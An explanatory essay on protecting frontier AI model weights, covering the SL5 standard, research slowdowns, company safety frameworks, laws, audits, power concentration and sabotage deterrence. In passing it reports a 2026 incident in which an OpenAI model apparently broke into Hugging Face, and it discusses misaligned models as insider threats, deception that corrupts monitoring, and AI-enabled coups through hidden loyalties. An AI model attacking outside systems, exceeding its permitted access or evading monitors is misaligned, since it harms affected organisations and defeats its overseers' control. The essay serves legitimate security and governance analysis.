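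In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage accepts that security is hard and that companies are right to care about its cost. He expects most secrets about training methods to leak, but argues that a company can realistically protect the weights of its most important models, because the files are huge and few people need to read them directly. The company could keep the weights in something like a vault and let only certain kinds of requests and answers through. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one.

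Brundage points out that nobody has destroyed New York with a stolen nuclear weapon, and that companies routinely protect the cryptographic keys on which secure web browsing depends. The nuclear comparison supports his distinction between weights and ideas, since Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb but not a bomb. However, a missing warhead is easier to notice than a copied file. Companies can use cryptographic keys constantly without exposing them, but a key is short and is used for one simple calculation, so it fits in a small device, while a large model has to run on many chips at once. The finding that thieves could compress weights also weakens his argument from size.

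Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success, because the same system can reasonably be called secure or breakable. Suppose a company had an 85 percent chance of holding off a state's top-priority operation for two years. That would be a great improvement on today. But if the state kept trying and the odds stayed the same for each two-year period, the chance of avoiding theft for six years would be 0.85 cubed, or about 61 percent.

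### What the SL5 standard requires

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a company would have to build to reach SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading AI companies. The group wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first draft, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

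The draft's main use case is a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Training and internal research take place on a network with no outside connections, and the weights sit in more tightly guarded areas of that network called *weight enclaves*.

| Requirement | Likely effect on work |
|---|---|
| The network has no connection to any outside network | A public chatbot can't run on it |
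| Each enclave occupies a single site, with a physical limit on outgoing data | Staff must carry large transfers on encrypted drives, which may rule out training across several sites |
| Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave | Researchers can't write and run code interactively beside the weights |
| Two people with the highest clearance must be present in secure areas | Everyone else needs a continuous escort |
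| Secure areas have radio shielding and no wireless devices | Staff can't carry phones or work from home |
| The company isolates and screens all outside data | New training data and software arrive late |

These rules make SL5 more achievable by exempting public products. RAND had also said that supporting a public service at SL5 needed more research. The compromise seems sensible, since stealing an unreleased model would do the most harm. But to sell the model later, a company has to put a copy somewhere less secure, so the model has SL5 protection only until its release.

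Thiergart and colleagues leave three large questions open. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data or other content meant to attack a model. They say the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. The third is whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between enclaves. If it can't, companies may have to give up training a model across distant data centres.

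Chips are another obstacle. The draft requires chips that can protect a model even if an attacker has physical access or controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so companies have to request them long before they need them.

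The draft also has no measures specific to misaligned models, although Thiergart and colleagues count such models as insider threats and say that defences against states would cover much of the problem. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, four months after the draft, made that omission more serious. An isolated network would have cut the models off from the internet, but not necessarily from other systems inside the company.

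Nobody has yet shown that a network built this way would withstand an attack by a state. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is now building mock data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. If skilled attackers try to break into them, the results will be better evidence than the opinions that people in this debate have mostly relied on.

### What strict security does to research

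In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said this estimate was not well calibrated. He drew on RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research might take five years. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team in 2022, when it had two part-time people, and by early 2024 it had grown to a few dozen.

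If a company spent a third of its budget on security and its progress fell in proportion, it would make eight months of progress in a year. It would end the year four months behind an identical rival that spent nothing extra on security, which is about how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on average. The real share could be smaller, because the cost of guards and secure buildings doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training runs. But the budget share doesn't include the time staff lose to security measures.

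Brundage thinks lost time is the larger drawback. Restricting access to a model leaves fewer people able to improve it, and teams that can't discuss their results may repeat each other's work or miss each other's mistakes. Researchers may have to wait for approval before they run an experiment, install a tool or take data out of the secure network. Some would move to a competitor with looser rules. Brundage says requiring security clearances for everyone would be unworkable because many essential researchers at American companies are not citizens.

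Some measures also create new security problems. A company that writes its own tools no longer depends on outside programmers, any of whom might slip in malicious code. But popular public software has far more users to find its flaws, so the company's own tools may contain more hidden weaknesses.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow AI research. Ladish's figure of one third is a guess, and Brundage uses a 50 percent slowdown as an example of one that no company would accept. The closest real cases are the training delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but both companies were also improving other safeguards at the time, so nobody can tell how much of either delay security caused.

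A company could measure how much a restricted network slows research by timing similar projects inside and outside it. The slowdown would depend heavily on the tools the company gave its researchers. RAND thinks that well-designed software for querying a model can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

### Whether safety research suffers more

Some safety researchers argue that strict security would slow their work more than it would slow capabilities work. Much of their research consists of experiments on the strongest available model, such as testing how it responds to a form of safety training or looking for ways around the system that monitors it. A weaker model may not show the behaviour they are worried about. Capabilities researchers trying to make training cheaper can often test ideas on small models that need little protection.

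The rules in the SL5 draft only partly support this argument. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, needs direct access to the weights, so it would have to take place in an enclave. The ban on interactive coding would slow it, as would the limits on outgoing data, because records of a model's internal activity can be very large. But the same rules apply to training and fine-tuning, so they would slow capability research too. Researchers who only need to ask a model questions and study its answers could work outside the enclave.

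Strong security would probably hurt outside researchers the most. An academic or an independent evaluator would need an escort to enter a secure area, and the company would have to trust them with some of its most valuable secrets. Outsiders often check a developer's safety claims but rarely help it train leading models, so losing them would mainly harm safety.

Isolation would also make some safety research less dangerous. OpenAI's July 2026 hacking tests would have posed much less risk to other companies if it had run them on a network with no outside connection. Isolation might therefore hurt safety research as a whole less than it would hurt interpretability or outside evaluation.

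### How competition weakens security

Ladish calls the result a "tragedy of the commons". Companies that spend heavily on security bear the whole cost, while everyone benefits from fewer dangerous models in the wrong hands. He thinks commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. Brundage adds that a company may face no consequences for a breach if the public never finds out.

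A simple calculation shows how a close race makes this worse. If a company cares only about its lead over a rival that might rob it, extra security is worthwhile when

fall in the chance of theft × months of lead a theft would cost > months that security costs

Suppose better security would cut the annual chance of theft from 50 percent to 10 percent but delay progress by four months. A company with a twelve-month lead would preserve an average of 4.8 months of that lead (0.4 × 12), so the security would be worth the delay. A company with a four-month lead would preserve only 1.6 months and would do better without the added security. A theft that cut the first company's lead to four months would therefore also remove its competitive reason to prevent another.

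This supports the idea that racing and weak security reinforce each other, although real companies also want to protect their revenue and reputation. The effect is weaker if theft does little to shorten leads, or if security is cheap. A company loses few customers when a foreign government secretly steals from it, so it may have less reason to pay for protection than the calculation implies.

Sharing the costs could help to break the cycle. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for research on confidential computing, and for free, well-documented software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. Each company would then have less to develop itself. Nevo proposes a national sprint towards SL5. Several company leaders also say they want to slow down together, which would let each company delay a training run to improve security without falling behind the others.

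### What companies have promised

The latest company policies openly tie security to what competitors do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. Google uses "SL2+" to mean SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

| What the model can do | Level | Google's reasoning |
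|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited or moderate resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Give substantial help with severe cyberattacks | SL2+ | Defenders can adapt after a theft, so stronger security is probably not worth its cost to innovation |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
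| Greatly speed up AI development | SL3 | A thief could build stronger models, though much of the benefit would come from the systems around the model |
| Fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google, at similar cost | SL4 | A thief could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

The reasoning about weapons assumes that a more capable thief would not sell the model on to terrorists.

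Google says SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", and it considers all its recommended levels ineffective unless the whole field applies them. It also allows itself a lower level if its security at least matches that of rivals with similar models. If every company used that exception, they could all stay below the recommended levels indefinitely.

Google's argument is sound when several companies have equally capable models. Suppose there are three such companies, and a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing each one's model, independently of the others. The chance that it gets at least one model is 87.5 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 10 percent, that chance falls only to 77.5 percent. If all three do, it falls to 27 percent.

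The argument is much weaker for the first company to develop a new capability. Until a rival catches up, a thief can't get an equivalent model anywhere else, so keeping the capability from thieves depends entirely on the leader's own security. That company might well be the first to automate AI research, which is where Google most wants the whole field to act together.

Anthropic has made a similar change. In its original 2023 policy, it promised stronger protection against theft for more dangerous models, and a pause if it couldn't provide that protection in time. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause and made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that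 if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

In the July policy, Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it promises to match them. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and some of them are careless, which is the closest of the three cases to the present situation. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious research into defences against the best-resourced attackers and to keep logs of all critical AI development.

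OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in May to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. According to that document, the company's older Preparedness Framework still sets its approach to the most serious risks and can go beyond what the law requires. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

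AI companies' record on past promises is a reason for caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well AI companies kept their voluntary commitments, which found that they did worst on securing model weights. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The paper also warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards. Google's and Anthropic's 2026 policies, which came out after the scoring, contain such comparisons.

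### What the law requires

The European Union and California both have laws that bear on the security of weights, but neither requires a particular RAND security level. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories agree to choose which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This goal is close to that of SL3, but each company decides how to meet it.

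The code also commits companies to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which has to go beyond best practice (METR, 2025). If regulators enforce this strictly, one company's improvement could raise the standard for all of them. Google's exception could instead lower the standard, because Google can use a rival's weak security to justify weak security of its own.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure the weights of unreleased models. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. That is a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. The rule could also discourage ambitious promises, because a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less.

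So neither law clearly requires a company to stop an attack by a capable state. This leaves the competitive problem mostly unsolved, because a company that aims for SL5 still can't be sure its rivals will have to do the same.

### The value of partial security

Moving from SL2 to SL3 could stop criminals from stealing a model, even if foreign intelligence services still could. Because criminals are more likely than states to sell copies, this could prevent much of the spread to terrorists and fraudsters. It would do much less to prevent a rival state from using a stolen model to catch up.

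The main benefit of strong security against states is delay. A defence only has to last until a state can get an equally good model without stealing it. Suppose an open-weight model will match a new closed model after seven months, and a state has a 20 percent chance of stealing the closed one in each month. The chance that the closed model goes unstolen for all seven months is only 21 percent. If better security cuts the monthly chance of theft to 5 percent, that rises to 70 percent. The average time the state has the stolen model before the open one matches it falls from about three months to one, counting no theft as zero and assuming any theft happens at the end of a month. A determined state would probably still steal such a model within a few years, so the defence would fail a test of whether it can keep states out indefinitely.

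Companies can also reduce the burden of security by giving the strictest protection to only a few models. Brundage imagines a company trading more convenience for security with its most sensitive models. But a model able to do AI research would be both the one most worth protecting and the one its staff most wanted to use. Automation might ease this conflict, because a company whose models do most of the research needs to give fewer people access to the weights.

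RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply from one level to the next. It makes an exception for measures that take years to prepare, which a company in a hurry should start early. Secure buildings and new chips are the clearest examples. A company that orders them only after it has built an automated researcher may have to run that model for years with weaker protection.

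## How strong security could itself raise risk

A developer that reached SL5 would keep out thieves and saboteurs. It might also keep out the people who check its safety claims, leave a few executives in sole control of a very capable model, and alarm a foreign government that could no longer see or stop its work. These dangers arise because the security works, whereas any strict security slows research, even if it fails to stop attackers.

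### Secret weights and secret risks

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, saw the July 2026 break-in as proof that secrecy is bad for safety. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes him as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), he wanted the details of the attack released for others to study, and $100 million worth of computing power provided to help build cyber defences.

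Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on the company's own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. This also avoided sending the attacker's data, and the login details it contained, to another company.

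This is a good reason for defenders to have a capable model they can run themselves, but a weak reason to leave the best models poorly guarded, because a provider could give verified defenders an account with fewer restrictions without giving them the weights. Hugging Face itself says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

A model's weights can be kept secret without hiding its risks, because outsiders don't need a copy to learn what the model can do, how it has misbehaved and what protects it. Publishing the weights also doesn't reveal everything they need to know. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), written for a US government consultation, said the benefits of openness depend on transparency about more than the model itself.

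OpenAI kept the weights secret but disclosed many of the risks after the July incident. It encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, but also arranged for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the report.

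Six days is a short time to study events that spanned 18 days and involved many copies of several models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. A developer at SL5 could allow this but would have to plan for it in advance, because everything the researchers need would be inside its most restricted areas.

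### Letting auditors in safely

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditors have to take on trust. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
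|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Accept most of what the company tells them | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Gather direct evidence over several months | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Can examine all the company's activities and monitor them for years | Very sophisticated deception, such as corrupted monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
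| AAL-4 | Assume that the company may be trying hard to cheat | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Even the higher costs are small compared with the cost of developing a leading model, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

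Many methods for protecting secrets during an audit come from other industries. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean rooms", isolated places or computer systems where a few approved people can study confidential information. An AI developer could likewise have auditors work on its premises or on monitored devices, and divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. The company should also be unable to watch the auditors' tests, since it could use what it saw to prepare its models to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

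Security and scrutiny are compatible in principle, but they conflict more as an audit gets deeper. Auditors may need a version of the model without safeguards to find its worst behaviour. They may also need to examine or modify the weights for greater assurance, and that access would make the auditors better targets for spies.

METR's experience shows that attackers do go after auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole a key to publicly available models from an application that one of its researchers had put online. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its tests normally involve heavy use and the developer had provided the credits for free, so no bill or spending limit drew attention to the theft.

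In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to leading models, probed METR's systems. At about the same time, a bug exposed a database of unpublished test data to outsiders. The database included some sensitive material from AI models, which METR had added by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes that the hackers never discovered it and that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

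The sensitive material METR describes consists of model outputs, keys and confidential information about companies. Losing it could do harm, but a developer can at least cancel a stolen key. Letting auditors use a model through a monitored connection, or work on the developer's premises, should therefore add far less risk than sending them the weights.

Whistleblowers are harder to accommodate. The controls that catch a spy copying documents will also catch an employee collecting evidence of a hidden danger, and a company could call almost any disclosure a security breach. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected reporting channels and rewards for whistleblowers. They also want auditors to assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors in other fields do. An employee at an SL5 company wouldn't need to smuggle out files if they could tell an independent auditor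 where to look. This works only if the auditor has the right to look there and the company can't punish the employee.

### Who controls a well-guarded model

If nobody can steal a leading model, its developer or government may keep its lead longer. That could leave time for safety work, but it could also give whoever controls the model a great deal of power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how security could help a small group use AI to take over a country. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably let fewer people use the most capable ones, but chief executives may exempt themselves from the restrictions, and heads of state may demand access on grounds of national security.

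The report refers to AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons development. An executive with sole access to millions of copies of such a model would depend less on the cooperation of employees, who today might refuse an order or alert the authorities. Replacing staff with AI, as Dean's security forecast predicts, would leave a company with far fewer potential spies but also far fewer people who could notice its leaders abusing their power.

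A government might merge the leading companies to protect them, which would concentrate power further. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether this would make models harder to steal. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. But its importance might provoke stronger attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and a very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. The paper concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but that rivals would try harder, and that it is unclear which effect would be larger.

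A merger would do more to concentrate power. No competing company would have the knowledge and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government. The note tentatively concludes that merging the companies would do more harm than good, but describes this as very uncertain. It says the conclusion could be wrong if only a single project could achieve adequate security.

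The best reply is that the US government could secure several companies without merging them, by providing strong protection or requiring it. A law could also make the leading developer share its models in a controlled way. Forethought suggests requiring it to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The law could also make it sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute takes account of better training methods as well as chips.

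Weak security also spreads power, because rivals can steal models they couldn't build themselves. But the group most able to steal a model is probably a foreign intelligence service, and its theft would give no new power to the courts, legislators or competitors who could restrain the developer at home. The theft might even strengthen the developer's leaders, who could use it as a reason to demand emergency powers.

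### Security that also binds the leaders

Some security measures protect against a takeover as well as theft. Forethought wants security that would stop even a chief executive from secretly using a model without safeguards or giving a model a hidden loyalty. Several people would have to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and the company would log what the model did. Different teams would handle different stages of development, and several people would review the training code. The company would also keep a hash of the finished weights in several safe places.

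A company could satisfy many of the rules designed to stop foreign spies without protecting against its own leaders. The SL5 draft requires two people to be present in secure areas, but that does little to restrain a chief executive who can dismiss them both or change the rule. Restraining leaders requires giving responsibility for some approvals and logs to people outside their control, such as independent auditors or officials from more than one branch of government.

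Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that this would be harder if they were well established and didn't slow work much. That seems right for a company whose employees and customers can still object, but it is less reassuring for a project that has already replaced most of its staff with AI and has no serious competitors.

The report also recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, rather than with one person or with everyone. For example, employees and auditors should have access to AI that can do AI research, so that they can detect any hidden loyalties others use it to create in AI systems. This conflicts with the advice to restrict such a model to as few people as possible. Letting more people use the model without letting them copy its weights would reduce the conflict.

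### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Strong security at one country's AI companies could also make war more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). It is named after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state that built superintelligence might use it to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it. Either would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage the project before it finished. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence. The researchers think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and that the standoff could postpone superintelligence without a treaty.

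They arrange the possible responses from mild to severe:

1. Spying on a developer's communications, staff and buildings
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading training, and the theft of weights
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. Physical attacks on them
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI

The argument against hardening draws on nuclear history. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles, because a country that could shield itself might be more willing to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings not to fortify large data centres, and warn that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. They also think that making AI companies secure against a superpower is implausible, and that trying would take years, drive away foreign researchers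 and "heighten MAIM escalation risks".

But they do want weights kept from well-funded terrorists and from insiders who would publish them for ideological reasons, which requires roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. They argue that publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to create biological weapons.

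That middle position may be hard to maintain. If a foreign intelligence service can steal the weights, how far they spread depends partly on how well that service guards its copy. AI is also making hacking cheaper, so to keep out terrorists, a company may soon need defences that would once have stopped a state. It would then have to give up either some of its protection against terrorists or some of the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

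### Whether hardening invites an early attack

SL5 would make spying, theft and covert sabotage much harder, but it wouldn't stop a missile, so a rival state could still disrupt the project by more dangerous means. If the developer's government thought its rival would never dare to use force, it might feel free to race, and being wrong about that could lead to war.

The rival might also attack while it still could. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a foreign AI project will become a bid for dominance, which would cost the rival 100 units of harm. Sabotage would cost it 5 units, in retaliation for example, and would work half the time. If the rival waits, it will learn whether the project is dangerous before deciding whether to attack, but by then SL5 may have cut the chance of successful sabotage to 10 percent. The rival's expected losses are:

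| Situation | Sabotage now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 | 0.2 × (5 + 0.5 × 100) = 11 |
| SL5 on the way | 15 | 0.2 × (5 + 0.9 × 100) = 19 |
| SL5 on the way, but inspections halve the perceived danger | 5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 100) = 9.5 |

Without hardening, the rival does better by waiting. If it expects SL5, it does better by attacking immediately, even though it thinks the project is probably harmless. If inspections reassure it, waiting becomes slightly better again. At the original 20 percent, the rival would also wait if it stood to lose more than 10 units by carrying out the sabotage. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a rival has the most reason to attack early when it would lose little by doing so and strongly suspects the project is dangerous.

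Long preparations could also raise risk, because a company that takes years to build secure sites gives a rival years to notice and act. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and point out that a rival could sabotage it during construction. The six-month activation that the SL5 draft aims for would shorten the period in which a rival might be tempted to act, but it wouldn't hide the buildings.

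### Whether the restraint exists

The argument against hardening assumes that fear of sabotage holds states back now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt this. AI is harder to count than missiles and planes, and measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same project and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

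It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A new model that speeds up research by half might be a commercial product, the start of a bid for dominance, or both. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the problems that have no neat technical solution. If a government doesn't know what would provoke an attack, the threat of sabotage can't reliably deter it.

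Escalation is the most serious objection. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless activity. They are also unsure that cyberattacks would stop a project. But they say a country might risk war if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If nobody believes the threat until the last moment, it seems a poor way to prevent a conflict.

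These objections weaken the case against SL5 more than they strengthen the case for it. If fear of sabotage isn't holding anyone back today, strong security wouldn't remove a restraint. But a government that can't measure its rival's progress may still panic, and strong security would make that progress even harder to see.

If countries agreed to inspections, their rivals could learn some of what they now learn by spying. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that AI inspectors could examine a site and report only whether it was building a forbidden kind of model, so that no secrets leaked. Brundage and colleagues think that agreements between the United States and China might need audits at AAL-4, which isn't yet feasible. A country that tightened security at its AI companies now would therefore do so before there was a reliable way to reassure its rivals.

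### If only one side reaches SL5

Suppose an American company reaches SL5 before it finishes a model that can do most AI research by itself. Its main Chinese rival is six months behind and remains at SL2. The direct benefit of SL5 is that China can't easily steal the model. Such a theft might eliminate the American lead. Each argument that SL5 could also cause harm depends on different assumptions.

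| Argument | Little or no added risk if | More risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Independent auditors can work inside and report what they find | The company decides alone what outsiders learn |
| Concentration of power | Other companies are close behind and outsiders can check the leaders | The model pulls far ahead and a few people control it |
| MAIM | China believes the project is no threat, or never expected to be able to stop it | China expects a bid for dominance and thinks an attack would work |

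The argument about secrecy depends on whether the American company builds access for auditors into its secure areas from the start, and hardly at all on the rival's lack of security. If the company does this, SL5 could even improve scrutiny, because auditors could trust detailed logs that insiders couldn't easily alter.

A company's power within the United States depends more on its lead over other American companies than on the six-month lead over China. If another company has a similar model within weeks, protecting the model at SL5 gives the first company little extra power. But if the model speeds up research enough for the company to leave every competitor behind, security could help preserve that advantage for a long time. The company could reduce this danger by releasing the model, but the released copy would have weaker protection.

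The imbalance matters most under MAIM. The United States could still spy on the Chinese company and sabotage its work, while China would have lost most of its covert ways to respond. China might speed up its own programme, or try to act before the American defences were complete. The US government might use its more secure lead to slow down, or might conclude that nobody could stop it. Helping the Chinese company reach SL5 too would remove the imbalance, but neither country could then easily check on the other without inspections.

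Today the leading American companies are close together and the best Chinese developers publish their weights, so one company's move to SL5 would probably add little risk by concentrating power or provoking fear. Both risks would grow as models came closer to automating AI research, which is also when SL5 would be most valuable. To get the protection without provoking fear, a developer would need to start building secure facilities, and its government would need to start talks about inspection, while the developer's models are still too weak to cause alarm.
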